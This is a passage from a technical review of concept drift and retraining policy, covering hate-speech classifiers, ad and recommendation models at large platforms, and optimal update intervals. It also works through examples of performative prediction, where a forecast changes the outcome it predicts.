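where L(s, t) is the prediction error on text from year t of a model trained on text from year s. The excess grew with the distance between the years, and it grew faster when the training text was older than the test text.

They also tested finished models on 12 datasets of dated questions and documents, none from social media. On more recent material, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models, released in July 2026, were worse at predicting which papers a scientific article would cite but better at answering questions about the news. A newer and more capable model therefore doesn't guarantee a stable score. On *FreshBench*, an earlier benchmark that *Asking For An Old Friend* (2026) describes, newer models often lost accuracy faster on tasks about events after their release.

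Thomas and colleagues found that recent test results are the best guide for choosing a classifier. They compared two ways of predicting a model's score for the coming year. Using last year's score gave an error about a third smaller than using the average of all earlier years, which is in effect what an undated benchmark provides. Di Bonaventura and colleagues also found no clear relation between a model's rank on the standard hate speech benchmarks and its rank in their year-by-year test.

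Commercial language models add a kind of system drift that does not come from the social network. The company that runs the model can update or withdraw it, and the analyst may have to switch to a different one. Even if the new model is better, it will make different mistakes. By the same calculation as before, GPT-3.5-turbo labelled about 75 percent of the 2022 Reddit posts as hateful, and GPT-4o labelled about 50 percent. A monitor that switched from GPT-3.5-turbo to GPT-4o would have shown hate speech falling by about a third, with no change in what people wrote.

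An analyst can see when a model is replaced by one with a new name, but an update under the same name would look like a change in public behaviour. The analyst cannot refit a model that belongs to someone else, but can label a fixed set of posts and run them through the service at regular intervals. If the results for those posts change, the service has changed. If they stay the same while accuracy on newly labelled posts falls, newer posts differ from older ones. After a switch, an analyst who has kept the original posts, and not only the weekly totals, can also reclassify them all with the new model and recalculate the series from the beginning.

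## Company measurements: click and recommendation models

Müller and Salathé had fewer than 12,000 labels for three years of vaccine tweets, because people had to read each tweet to label it. A click model's labels take almost no work to collect, because each time a platform shows an ad, the user either clicks on it or doesn't, usually within seconds. Companies can therefore refit these models far more often than anyone can refit a flu model.

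Companies that run large ad and recommendation models have two reasons to retrain them often. First, these models store a separate list of numbers, called an embedding, for each user, ad or video, and learn it from past clicks. An ad that first appeared this morning has no useful embedding until the model has trained on this morning's clicks. Second, even small losses of accuracy cost money at this scale. *QuickUpdate* (Matam, Ramezani and colleagues, 2024), a paper by Meta engineers, mentions a company requirement that new ways of saving and compressing models lose less than 0.01 percent of accuracy.

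### Facebook's freshness experiment

*Practical Lessons from Predicting Clicks on Ads at Facebook* (2014) reports on click models that were trained on one day of data and tested on each of the next six days. Their predictions got worse as the gap between training and testing grew. The paper estimates that training daily instead of weekly would reduce normalised entropy by about 1 percent.

Normalised entropy (NE) is

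NE = −(1/N) Σ [y_i ln p_i + (1 − y_i) ln(1 − p_i)] ÷ −[p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p)],

where p_i is the predicted click probability for case i, y_i is 1 for a click and 0 otherwise, and p is the average click rate in the test data. A model that always predicts the average scores 1, and a better model scores lower. The researchers also measured calibration directly, as the number of clicks the model expected divided by the number observed.

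Errors affect the two measures differently than they affect AUC. Suppose a platform shows two ads equally often, and 1 percent of users click on ad A and 3 percent on ad B. A model predicts twice the true rate for both.

| | Prediction for A | Prediction for B | Expected ÷ observed clicks | NE | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2% | 6% | 2 | 1.04 | 0.63 |
| Output halved | 1% | 3% | 1 | 0.97 | 0.63 |

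The original model ranks the ads correctly, but by NE it does worse than predicting the average click rate for every ad. Halving its predictions corrects the calibration but keeps ad B ranked above ad A, so AUC doesn't change.

Google handled this kind of error in a separate step. In *Ad Click Prediction*, McMahan, Holt and colleagues (2013) describe a correction layer that turns a prediction p into γp^κ, with γ and κ fitted to recent clicks. Setting γ = 0.5 and κ = 1 halves every prediction. A more flexible increasing curve worked better for very low and very high predictions. But the researchers warned that they could not guarantee the effect of such corrections, because the predictions influence which ads people see and therefore which clicks the system records.

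Clicks, like tweets, are harder to predict in some periods than in others. McMahan and colleagues point out that even perfect estimates of click probability have a higher error when the click rate is closer to 50 percent. Normalized entropy (NE) adjusts for the average click rate but not for other reasons why a day may be hard to predict. Some of the decline in accuracy over Facebook's six test days could therefore have occurred because the later days were harder to predict. Google's engineers compared models only on the same data, and tested each model on new cases just before training on them.

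The Facebook researchers concluded that data freshness helped only slightly, and much less than adding a valuable input or choosing the right type of model. The best inputs described the history of the user or the ad, and combining decision trees with logistic regression beat either method alone by more than 3 percent.

### From six hours to one minute

By the early 2020s, Meta was training its recommendation models continuously, and the main delay was in getting new parameters to the machines that make predictions. Meta's *Model Freshness Systems at Scale* (2025) describes how the company shortened this delay.

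In 2021–2022, Meta's training system published a full snapshot, a copy of the whole model, every few hours. Each prediction machine stopped taking requests while it loaded the copy, so Meta needed spare machines to handle those requests. An update took three to six hours to reach users. Smaller snapshots and faster copying between machines reduced this delay to one or two hours for some important models.

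In 2022–2023, Meta began to send partial updates every 15 minutes and load them while the model was in use, so a model could temporarily contain a mixture of old and new parameters. For many models, this did not harm predictions. The change reduced the delay to 10–30 minutes.

Since 2024, Meta's training system has streamed updates, sending each block of the model's parameters as soon as it changes. The delay is now about one minute.

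Matam and colleagues tested partial updates on one of Meta's largest models. Its accuracy loss exceeded 0.6 percent after seven hours without an update. But 58 percent of the model changed within ten minutes, so sending every change would have used more network capacity than sending the full model once an hour.

They therefore ranked the embeddings by importance. During training, the system keeps a running measure of how strongly the data have pushed each embedding to change. The engineers sent the 10 percent of embeddings whose measure had changed most since the last update. In one test, this gained as much accuracy as a full update would have. Choosing the embeddings with the highest measure overall gained 70 percent as much. The difference makes sense, since a very popular video can have a high measure long after the model has learned all it can about that video.

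When each update covered 10 percent of the embeddings, the model stayed within 0.005 percent of a fully updated one for ten hours. Small errors build up in the embeddings that these updates skip, so the system still needs an occasional full update.

### Different parts, different schedules

The embeddings make up more than 99 percent of such a model. The rest is shared weights, called dense parameters, which combine the embeddings into a prediction. According to Meta, updating item embeddings can bring substantial gains even when the delay is already close to zero, while updates to the shared weights can wait tens of minutes.

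The gap between update schedules is even wider at ByteDance, the developer of TikTok. *Monolith* (Liu, Zou and colleagues, 2022) describes a system that updates embeddings about every minute and shared weights once a day, when traffic is lowest. A few clicks can change a new video's embedding, but they hardly move the shared weights, which are affected by every case in the training data. If 100,000 embeddings change in a minute, the update is about 400 megabytes, for a model of several terabytes.

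Frequent updates can also leave some embeddings out of date. Wang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Feature Staleness Aware Incremental Learning for CTR Prediction*, studied models that learn mainly from the newest data. If no recent case involves personal care products, for example, the embedding for that category stays the same while the shared weights change, so the embedding no longer matches the weights. The longer a feature had been absent, the less accurate the model was when that feature returned. Replaying some old cases that contained the missing features, and limiting how much rarely seen embeddings could change, raised AUC by 1.21 percent on average over other incremental methods.

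Fresh training data must also match the data available to the model when it made the prediction. *Versioned Late Materialization for Ultra-Long Sequence Training in Recommendation Systems at Scale* (2026) describes a pipeline that reconstructs each user's history as it stood at that moment. If the training examples contained a different version of the history, the model would learn a relationship that doesn't hold in deployment.

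### Three levels of checking

A faulty update can do damage before anyone notices, and checking for faults takes time. Meta lets the owners of each model choose between three levels of checking:

- Full validation takes tens of minutes and includes NE. Then 10 percent of the machines load the new version and run it for 15 minutes before the others follow.
- Light validation takes a few minutes. The update then goes to all machines at once, or in two stages with a one-minute wait between them.
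- Real-time updates get only basic checks before release, and the system relies on detecting failures quickly and returning to the previous version.

Meta uses the first level for full snapshots, which can change the structure of a model. The third level relies on failures being rare and doing less harm than the delay would.

### How fast do click models age?

The measured rates of loss differ widely. Facebook's 2014 models got about 1 percent worse in NE over a week, while Matam and colleagues' model got worse by more than half that amount in seven hours. The newer model was much larger and probably depended more on embeddings for individual users and items.

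A model can lose accuracy even when its inputs are kept up to date. The researchers measured this in *X-split Argus*, which relies on stored summaries of users' histories, by updating the histories while leaving the model's parameters fixed. The model's advantage over the existing production system shrank by about 0.05 percentage points of NE per day. The advantage was 0.81 percent to begin with, so at that rate it would disappear in a little over two weeks, though the test covered gaps of only up to four days. The team now updates the model every day on the latest three days of clicks.

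*Long-History User Transformers for Real-Time Ad Ranking* (Ovchinnikov, Smirnov and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar design at the Russian search company Yandex, using stored summaries of each user's history produced by a large model. It measured the effects of ageing summaries and an ageing model separately. The gain over the production system fell by 0.38 points when the summaries were five days old, and by 3.40 points when the model was six months old. The deployed version's total gain on the same type of ads was 11.7 percent.

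From this, Ovchinnikov and colleagues concluded that regular retraining matters much more than refreshing the summaries. They recalculate a user's summary when the user clicks on an ad, and refresh everyone else's once a week. This policy seems sensible, but the figures don't show that the model deteriorates faster than the summaries. The summaries lost about 0.08 points per day over five days, and the model about 0.02 points per day over six months. A smaller model that supplied the user's latest events also limited the loss from outdated summaries.

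Their points are the reduction in prediction error divided by the number of clicks, which gives larger numbers than percentages of NE. If 5 percent of the ads received a click, a loss of 3.40 points would be roughly 1 percent in NE, about what Facebook's models lost in a week. But the Yandex model was one input to a ranking system with about a thousand others, which would have reduced the effect of the loss.

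### Tests of faster updates

Liu and colleagues tested different update intervals on a public dataset of ad clicks from the advertising company Criteo. They trained a model on five days of data, then kept training it through the next two days while varying how often the new parameters went into use. AUC is on a scale of 0 to 100.

| Interval between updates | AUC |
|---|---|
| No updates | about 79.4 |
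| 5 hours | 79.66 |
| 1 hour | 79.78 |
| 30 minutes | 79.80 |

Updating every five hours gave most of the benefit. Shortening the interval from one hour to 30 minutes added only 0.02, not much more than the uncertainty in the figures. Liu and colleagues still recommend updating as often as possible.

The paper also reports a seven-day live experiment on one of ByteDance's ad models, in which continuous training improved AUC by 14 to 18 percent over batch training. This is about thirty times the relative gain in the Criteo test. The paper doesn't explain the difference or give the age of the batch model, so the result is little evidence of how much better it is to update every minute than, say, every few hours.

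*Near-Zero-Overhead Freshness for Recommendation Systems via Inference-Side Model Updates*, a study by Yu, Chen and colleagues (2025) with a ByteDance co-author, found much faster ageing. Over one hour, a model without updates had a lower AUC than one updated every ten minutes, by 0.19 percent on one public dataset, 1.29 percent on ByteDance data and 2.24 percent on Criteo data. The Criteo figure is hard to reconcile with the small losses in Liu and colleagues' test. One possible reason is that Yu and colleagues' fixed model had less training, since it started from a checkpoint labelled "Day-1". In that case, some of the benefit of updating came from more data, not newer data.

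### Purchases that have not happened yet

Clicks come quickly, but advertisers often care more about purchases, which can take days or weeks. Until they buy, future buyers look the same in the data as people who will never buy. This problem is called delayed feedback.

Suppose 500 people click on an ad for shoes and 500 on an ad for sofas, and 50 people in each group eventually buy. On the first day, 35 buy shoes and 5 buy sofas. A model trained that evening predicts purchase rates of 7 percent for shoes and 1 percent for sofas, when both should be 10 percent. Only 40 of the 100 purchases have happened by then, so an analyst might divide every prediction by 0.4. This makes the average correct but gives 17.5 percent for shoes and 2.5 percent for sofas.

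A better correction weights each observed purchase by one divided by the probability of seeing it by then. A shoe purchase counts as 1/0.7 and a sofa purchase as 1/0.1, which makes both estimated rates 10 percent. But the sofa estimate depends on just five purchases, and the correction fails if people decide faster or slower than before, for instance during a sale.

*Delay Complexity Dimension* (2026) reports a test on about 16 million ad clicks with purchase delays of up to 30 days. A model that waited only a short time for its labels scored about 2 AUC points below one that had the final labels. Waiting 30 days closed the gap, and a weighting of this kind closed part of it with a shorter wait. The test used archived data, so waiting had no drawback. In a live system, a model that waits 30 days for every label learns from behaviour at least 30 days old.

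More frequent updates can make the problem worse, because the newest clicks have the most purchases still to come. Liu and colleagues' system stores the details of each recommendation on disk so that it can match them with a purchase days later. Different outcomes on one platform may also need different waiting times. *Multi-Objective Ranking for Live-Streaming* (2026) points out that subscriptions and purchases in live-streaming are so rare that collecting enough of them to learn from takes days.

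### How far to trust the companies' figures

No outside researcher could match the scale of these measurements. The main advertising surface in *X-split Argus* handles about a hundred thousand requests per second, which is enough traffic to make very small differences statistically clear. Companies can also test changes on real users. In a seven-day experiment, the new model increased clicks by 2.96 percent and a measure of the value of advertisers' sales by 4.65 percent, and a second experiment a month later confirmed the gains. Ovchinnikov and colleagues also found increases in clicks and revenue in live tests.

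But those experiments compared a new model design with an old one, rather than a fresh model with a stale one. Among these studies, only Liu and colleagues' live test varied the method of updating, and the size of its result is hard to interpret. Meta reports that fresher recommendations can significantly improve user engagement, but gives no figures. Yu and colleagues estimate that their faster updates are worth 1.6 to 4.1 percent of revenue, but they calculated this from other companies' reports of how accuracy affects revenue.

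The companies also choose their own metrics and publish few costs. *X-split Argus* reports that the new model needs 15 percent more graphics processors to serve the same traffic, but gives no figure for the cost of daily updating, which it calls small by comparison. Meta expects moving model updates between regions to become a substantial part of its infrastructure spending. Without fuller cost figures, outsiders can't tell whether cutting the last few minutes of delay from model updates is worth the money.

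Independent tests are much smaller. *Measuring the stability and plasticity of recommender systems* (Lavoura, Jungnickel and Vinagre, 2026) used book reviews by 1,488 people and relabelled half of the second year's books as new books to imitate a sudden change in the catalogue. Retraining on both years greatly improved recommendations for the second year and hardly affected those for the first. Some of that improvement was guaranteed by the test's design, because the old model could not have recommended books it had never seen. The researchers suggest that news and social media need models that adapt quickly, while books and music may benefit more from stable ones.

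### Forecasts with weekly ground truth

Updating click models every minute works because new labels arrive that often. A flu model gets one new figure a week from the CDC. Its estimate can change daily as new searches come in, but refitting the model between CDC figures would give the same parameters unless earlier figures had been revised, because the labelled data would be the same.

The number of labels matters as much as how quickly they arrive. If a platform shows a million ads and 2 percent get a click, it records about 20,000 clicks, and chance typically moves this number by less than 1 percent. A large platform can therefore detect within minutes that a model is predicting 10 percent too many clicks. By contrast, ARGO's flu estimates were off by about 0.16 percentage points in an average week, even with regular refitting. An analyst can't tell from a single weekly error of that size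 whether anything has changed, and has to wait several more weeks.

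## Theory: how much history to use, how often to update, and forecasts that change behaviour

Collecting more weeks of data makes an estimate more reliable, but the older weeks may no longer describe the present. Simple models can show roughly how much history to use and how often an update is worth the effort. These models assume that forecasts don't affect drift, but some forecasts change the behaviour they predict.

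### The best window under steady drift

Suppose an analyst measures something once a week, such as the number of ill people per search. The true level changes each week by a random amount with variance q, and each measurement contains random noise with variance s. The analyst estimates the current level by averaging the last w measurements.

Averaging divides the variance of the noise by w, which leaves s/w. But the average also lags behind the true level. The latest step is missing from all but one of the w measurements, the step before it from all but two, and so on. Drift therefore adds an error of

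q × [(w − 1)² + (w − 2)² + … + 1²] ÷ w²,

which is about qw/3. The expected squared error is roughly

s/w + qw/3.

A longer window reduces the first term and increases the second. The sum is smallest where its derivative, −s/w² + q/3, is zero, which gives w = √(3s/q). With s = 1 and q = 0.03, the best window is 10 weeks.

| Window (weeks) | Error from noise | Error from drift | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
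| 3 | 0.33 | 0.03 | 0.36 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| 20 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| 52 | 0.02 | 0.52 | 0.54 |

A window half or twice the ideal length raises the error by only a quarter, so rough estimates of s and q are usually good enough.

This is a simplified model of a single average, but much of it carries over to larger models. In a model with p weights, noise contributes roughly ps/w, so if the drift term stays the same, the best window is √p times as long. This is one reason to give a model like ARGO two years of data. More measurements per week shorten the best window. With 100 a week instead of one, the variance of the weekly average falls to 0.01 and the best window shrinks to about a week. A platform with millions of clicks can therefore drop old data much sooner than a forecaster who gets one flu figure a week.

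*An Adaptive Algorithm for Learning with Unknown Distribution Drift* (Mazzetto and Upfal, 2023) describes a more general version of this trade-off. If the data change by at most Δ per step, a model trained on the last r cases has a statistical error of order √(ν/r), where ν measures how flexible the model is, and a drift error of up to order rΔ. The best r is then proportional to (ν/Δ²)^(1/3).

This bound allows for the worst case, in which every step goes in the same direction, whereas the steps of a random walk partly cancel out. If the level in the example rose by 0.17 every week, about the typical size of its random steps, the best window would be around four weeks instead of ten.

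### Why an abrupt break needs a different rule

If the level is constant except for one jump of 2 four weeks ago, six of the last ten measurements come from before the jump. A ten-week average is therefore off by 1.2 on average, and its expected squared error is 0.10 + 1.44 = 1.54. Averaging only the four weeks since the jump gives an expected squared error of 0.25.

No fixed window works well here. Before the jump, the analyst should use all the data, because none of it is out of date. After the jump, the analyst should use only the data collected since then, so the window shrinks at first and then grows by a week every week.

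But old data can still be useful after a small break. If the level had jumped by only 0.3, the ten-week average would have an error of 0.13, about half that of the four-week average. Webb and colleagues similarly advise keeping and refining the old model after a small abrupt drift.

Analysts rarely know the size of a break or when it happened. Mazzetto and Upfal's method starts with the most recent case and keeps doubling the window, each time comparing the latest r cases with the latest 2r. It stops when the two differ by more than noise would explain. In the example, the averages of the latest one, two and four weeks would all be near the new level, but the eight-week average would be about 1 lower. That is nearly three times the typical difference from noise alone, so a sensible version of the rule would stop at four weeks.

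Mazzetto and Upfal proved that their method performs within a constant factor of one that knows the amount of drift in advance, but the constants are large. Their formal threshold is more than four times the statistical error. A threshold that high would miss the jump in this example, so a user would probably need a lower one. The proof also requires independent observations, and weekly flu figures are far from independent.

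### What old data are worth

In *Time and the Value of Data*, Valavi, Hestness and colleagues (2022) measured ageing by how much current data would make a model as accurate as a given amount of old data. They trained a small variant of the language model GPT-2 to predict the next word in Reddit posts. Training on 100 megabytes of text that was about seven years old made the model only as accurate as training on 50 megabytes of current text.

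They also proved that even an unlimited amount of outdated data is worth only a limited amount of current data. In the random-walk example, unlimited measurements from ten weeks ago would reveal the level at that time exactly, but the change in level since then has a variance of 10 × 0.03 = 0.3. A single current measurement has an error variance of 1, so all the old data together is worth about 3.3 current measurements.

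A larger dataset therefore loses a larger share of its value as it ages, because it was more precise to begin with. Valavi and colleagues conclude that companies that collect data faster should retrain more often. They also argue that adding old data can lower accuracy, as the 52-week window does in the table.

In *Time Dependency, Data Flow, and Competitive Advantage* (2022), Valavi, Hestness and colleagues compared Reddit forums by the time it took for 100 megabytes of text to lose half of its value:

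| Forum | Half-life (years) |
|---|---|
| History | over 100 |
| Relationships | 66.7 |
| Technology | 12.8 |
| All of Reddit | 8.2 |
| Politics | 4.6 |
| World news | 3.0 |
| Hockey | 2.8 |

The longest half-lives are extrapolations, since Reddit only started in 2005. The half-lives also depend on the assumption of a smooth exponential decline, which fits some forums poorly. Political posts from October 2012 lost most of their value in 2015, as the next US presidential election approached. The value of hockey posts rose and fell with the season, an example of recurring drift. Just before a new season, an analyst who dropped all data older than a few months would discard the most useful posts.

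Half-lives for predicting the next word do not carry over directly to other tasks, such as classifying posts. Still, their range suggests that one update policy is unlikely to suit every topic on a platform.

### The best interval between updates

Suppose that a newly updated model loses nothing, and that the daily loss from using it then grows by a each day. After T days, the total loss is aT²/2, so the average per day is aT/2. If each update costs c, the average daily cost is

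c/T + aT/2.

As updates become less frequent, the first term falls and the second rises. The average cost is lowest at T = √(2c/a). With c = 50 and a = 1, this is 10 days, and the average cost is 5 + 5 = 10 per day. Updating every day would cost 50.5 per day, and updating every 30 days would cost 16.7. As with the window, small mistakes add little to the cost. Intervals of 5 and 20 days both cost 12.5 per day.

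In this model, the best time to update is when the total extra loss since the last update equals the cost of the next one. After 10 days, that loss is 1 × 10²/2 = 50, which equals c. An analyst can therefore add up the extra losses as they occur and update when the sum reaches c, without estimating a in advance.

Deploying a model also takes time. If each one is already d days old when it goes into use, the average cost becomes

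c/T + a(d + T/2).

The new term, ad, does not depend on T, so the best interval stays the same. A three-day delay raises the average cost from 10 to 13, and only faster deployment, not more frequent updating, can remove those 3 units. Meta, for example, cut its delay from hours to about a minute.

These results assume that the loss grows linearly, as it does under a random walk, where the expected squared error grows by q each period. But an abrupt break causes a large loss at once, and some losses level off once the model's old data no longer help it predict. If the loss levels off, a deployment delay does lengthen the best interval between updates, because each further period without an update adds less loss when the model is already outdated.

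Published methods use estimates from data instead of the straight line. *Cost-Effective Retraining of Machine Learning Models* (2023) defines a "staleness cost", the expected loss from answering current queries with an old model, and weighs it against the cost of retraining. Its method has three versions. The first retrains when the estimated staleness passes a threshold, the second retrains when the accumulated staleness does, and the third looks for the best fixed interval between retrainings. The second is close to the rule of adding up losses.

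Regol, Schwinn and colleagues (2025), in *When to retrain a machine learning model*, minimise the total

α × (number of retrains) + (sum of the model's error rates over all periods),

where α is the cost of retraining divided by the cost of getting every prediction in one period wrong. They also proved an upper limit on the number of retrains worth doing over a horizon of T periods:

T − √(α/L).

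Here L is the largest difference in error rate between consecutive periods' models on the same data. Suppose retraining costs as much as one period of wrong predictions (α = 1) and L is one percentage point. Over ten periods, the limit is 10 − √(1/0.01) = 0, so retraining can't save more than it costs. The limit is less useful when retraining costs little, because it is then close to T.

To decide whether to retrain, Regol and colleagues use the results of a few earlier models to forecast the accuracy of the current model and of models they have not yet trained. They retrain if a cautious estimate of the total cost, its 95th percentile, is lower with retraining than without. On six of seven datasets, this method had the lowest combined cost of the practical methods they tested.

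Redesigning a model to use new inputs raises a separate timing problem, because historical data don't include those inputs. In *The Challenger*, Digalakis, Pérignon and colleagues (2025) consider an organisation that could replace its current model with one that uses an extra source of data. Switching early brings benefits sooner, but the new model has had little data to learn from.

If the new model's shortfall shrinks in proportion to n^(−α), where n is the number of cases and α here is its speed of learning, the best time to train and evaluate it is proportional to T^(1/(1+α)), where T is the horizon. With α = 0.5, a horizon eight times as long means waiting four times as long. Whether to switch at all depends on the costs. Digalakis and colleagues warn that checking the new model early and often can lead an organisation to reject it because of a few noisy results.

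### A rule based on the probability of a shift

A fixed interval makes most sense when a model deteriorates steadily. Katz (2026), in *Retraining as Approximate Bayesian Inference*, proposes a rule that suits abrupt changes better. Retrain when

P(shift) > churn cost ÷ bias cost,

where P(shift) is the estimated probability that the process behind the data has changed. Churn cost is the cost of retraining when nothing has changed, including staff time and the risk of deploying a worse model. Bias cost is the loss from keeping an outdated model.

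The rule follows from comparing expected costs. Retraining costs C whether or not there has been a shift, and failing to respond to a real shift costs B. If the probability of a shift is P, the expected cost of doing nothing is P × B. Retraining has the lower expected cost when P × B > C, or P > C/B.

In Katz's example, churn costs about $1,000 and outdated forecasts cost $500 a day. If a shift has definitely happened, retraining pays off when the model would otherwise stay out of date for more than two days. Ten days of outdated forecasts would cost $5,000, so a 20 percent chance of a shift is enough to justify retraining.

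Katz, who leads a forecasting team at Airbnb, suggests setting a higher prior probability of a shift around events such as product launches and price changes. A team that forecasts flu from searches could do the same when a search engine announces a new feature.

The rule avoids the unnecessary updates of a calendar schedule, but it needs a credible estimate of P(shift), which is hard to get from a few noisy observations. It also considers only two options, retraining now or keeping the old model for the whole period. If the team can decide again tomorrow, waiting a day risks only $500 and may provide better evidence. Katz gives worked examples but doesn't test the rule on real data, and acknowledges that it is less useful for systems that update almost continuously. Operators of those systems instead have to decide how much each new case should change the model.

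### Forecasts that change the outcome

All these rules assume that updating a model does not affect what happens next. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) study predictions that change the outcomes they predict, which they call performative. For example, a bank that predicts a high risk of default may charge a borrower more interest, which makes default more likely.

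Let θ be the model's parameters and D(θ) the distribution of the data once people have responded to that model. Each refit chooses the next parameters, θ_(t+1), to minimise the average loss on D(θ_t), the data that the current model helped to produce. Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated refitting settles at a single stable model, whatever the starting point, if

ε < γ/β.

- ε (sensitivity) limits how much the data respond to the model. If the parameters change by one unit, the data distribution moves by at most ε, measured by how far one would have to move the data points, on average, to turn the old distribution into the new one.
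- γ (strong convexity) is the minimum upward curvature of the loss function. A larger γ means that the loss rises more steeply as the parameters move away from their best values.
- β (joint smoothness) limits how quickly the slope of the loss function changes when the parameters or the data change.

Each refit multiplies the distance from the stable model by at most εβ/γ. If this number is below 1, the distance shrinks towards zero.

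A one-line example shows what can happen. Suppose a website forecasts how many thousands of people will watch a video, and the actual audience is

y = 10 + bf,

where f is the forecast and b is its effect on the audience. After each video, the site uses the latest audience as its next forecast. With the loss function (y − f)²/2, both γ and β equal 1 and ε is the size of b, so the theorem guarantees convergence if b is between −1 and 1.

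With b = 0.5, a higher forecast leads the site to promote the video, which brings in more viewers. If the first forecast is 10 and each later forecast equals the previous audience, the audiences are 15, 17.5, 18.75 and so on, approaching 20. A forecast of 20 produces an audience of 10 + 0.5 × 20 = 20, so the forecast is accurate and another refit changes nothing, even though half of the audience came because of the forecast.

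b is negative if, for example, f forecasts the crowd at a beach and people stay away when they expect it to be busy. With b = −1.2, a forecast of 4.55 would be almost exactly right, but a first forecast of 5 brings a crowd of 4. If each crowd becomes the next forecast, the following crowds are 5.2, 3.76 and 5.49. Each error is 1.2 times as large as the one before, in the opposite direction. Refitting daily instead of weekly would only make the swings grow faster.

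A smaller correction fixes this. If the forecaster moves only halfway towards each new observation, the forecasts go from 5 to 4.5 to 4.55. Fitting to the last two observations also works, but more slowly. *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (2024) proves more generally that refitting on data from the last two deployed models is sure to converge in some cases where refitting on data from the latest alone may not. The guarantee extends to feedback about 15 percent stronger, by the paper's measure.

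Older data can therefore help by slowing the model's reaction to its own effects, a benefit that the window formula leaves out. But neither remedy helps when b is greater than 1, because any increase in the forecast then raises the outcome by an even larger amount, and smaller steps only delay the runaway growth.

In *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* (2020), Mendler-Dünner, Perdomo and colleagues give a similar example, in which predicting a fast journey attracts drivers and slows the traffic. They compared deploying a new model after every observation with collecting many observations before each deployment. In their experiments, deploying after every observation generally worked better when the model had little influence on the data, and waiting worked better when the influence was strong.

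Repeated refitting can converge even when the theorem does not guarantee it. Perdomo and colleagues simulated a bank that repeatedly refits a credit-scoring model to 18,357 loan records. Applicants could change 3 of their 10 recorded features, such as their number of open credit lines, to get a better score. Changing these features did not affect their chance of default.

Refitting settled within a few rounds when applicants responded weakly, and did not settle when they responded strongly. Adjusting the model slightly each round also settled in the weaker cases, although none of them met the theoretical condition for that method. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey, explains that when the condition is not met, refitting may still settle but is not guaranteed to.

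### A stable forecast is not always the best one

A stable model has the lowest loss of any model on the data that it helps to produce. The best model has the lowest loss when each model is tested on the data that it helps to produce itself. The two are the same in the video example, but Perdomo and colleagues use a biased coin to show that they can differ.

In one example, a film site shows each viewer a predicted chance of liking a certain film. Without the prediction's influence, 60 percent of viewers would like it. For every four percentage points the prediction is above 50, the true chance rises by one point. The site starts by predicting 50 percent, and its loss is the squared difference between the prediction and the result (1 for like, 0 for dislike).

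The stable prediction is 63.3 percent, because showing it makes 63.3 percent of viewers like the film. Its average loss is 0.2322. But a prediction of 70 percent has a lower loss, 0.2300, even though only 65 percent then like the film. The exaggerated prediction makes viewers' reactions slightly more predictable, which lowers the loss by more than the poor calibration raises it.

The best model therefore isn't always worth looking for, even when it differs from the stable one. A site that minimised its loss in this way would knowingly overstate how much people will like a film. For many purposes, the calibrated prediction of 63.3 percent is preferable.

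Perdomo and colleagues showed that, under certain conditions on the loss, stable and best models are close together when the effect on the data is weak. Without those conditions, the difference can be large. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives examples in which the stable model is arbitrarily worse than the best one, and one in which refitting settles on the worst possible model. An operator therefore can't conclude that a model is good because refitting no longer changes its parameters.

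### How large the effects are

The strength of feedback differs greatly between systems, but a field experiment shows that it can be strong in search. For *An engine not a camera*, Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024) built a browser extension that chose a new random arrangement of results for each search. More than 80 people used search engines as usual with the extension installed, and over five months it collected data on about 57,000 searches.

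On Google, moving the top result down one place reduced its clicks by 42 percent, and moving it down two places reduced them by more than 50 percent. When the extension also added advertisements or shopping boxes, the reduction was 66 percent, averaged over searches where these would normally appear. The result itself did not change, so the arrangement caused the difference.

Position seems to matter less for advertisements. *Performative Power* (2022) cites an earlier observational study of search ads, in which the first slot received 0.0048 more clicks per showing than the second, an increase of 21 percent. This means that moving an ad from the first slot to the second would reduce its clicks by about 17 percent, which is the figure to compare with the Google result.

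These figures measure how a ranking affects clicks, not the effects of repeated retraining, but they show how a loop could start. Suppose two equally good results, A and B, appear in first and second place. If A gets 100 clicks, B gets about 58. A model that ranks by raw clicks would keep A on top after every refit, and B would overtake it only if B were about 70 percent more attractive.

A small simulation shows how a recommendation feed can amplify a modest preference. The user always clicks on 5.5 percent of the sports stories and 4.5 percent of the news stories in the feed, which starts with equal numbers of both. After each refit, the share of sports stories in the feed becomes their share of the latest clicks.

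The first refit raises the share of sports stories in the feed from 50 to 55 percent. Sports then gets an even larger share of the clicks, so the second refit raises its share of the feed to 60 percent. After 10 refits it is 88 percent, and after 20 it is 98 percent. News almost disappears in 20 weeks with weekly refits, or in less than a day with hourly ones. On a chart of clicks, this would look as if the user had lost interest in news.

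The feed could avoid this by dividing clicks by the number of times each type of story appeared, which always gives 5.5 and 4.5 percent. Many click models do something similar by predicting the probability that a user clicks an item they see. This approach does not by itself correct for position on the page, and it provides no information about stories the feed never shows. A real user's interests could also change in response to the feed, and then the click rates would drift.

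### Following the world or the model's own influence

Frequent refitting can help even when a forecast has some influence on behaviour. In the video example with b = 0.5, if the underlying audience rises from 10 to 12, the stable forecast rises from 20 to 24, and successive refits give 22, 23 and 23.5. Each refit halves the remaining error, so weekly refits bring the forecast close to 24 within weeks, while monthly refits take months. This assumes that viewers respond fully between refits. If they respond slowly, each refit uses data from people who are still reacting to an earlier forecast.

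With b = −1.2, or in the feed that follows raw clicks, refitting more often makes the problem worse. The updates themselves cause part of the "drift", and a shorter interval causes more of it, so the formula for the best interval no longer applies.

An operator can distinguish outside changes from those the model causes by leaving one model in place for a while. In Perdomo and colleagues' theory, the same model always produces the same distribution of data, so any change that continues after people have finished responding must come from outside. If the data change only after each new deployment, the model is probably responsible. To estimate b directly, the operator could raise the forecast slightly for a random group of users. If the forecast rises by 1 and the outcome by 0.5, b is 0.5.

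A flu nowcast that only a few health officials read probably has a b close to zero, so refitting it every week keeps it tracking the illness. Google Flu Trends may have had a larger b in the winter of 2012–13, when its estimates were in the news.

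## How drift is detected, and how reliable the detectors are

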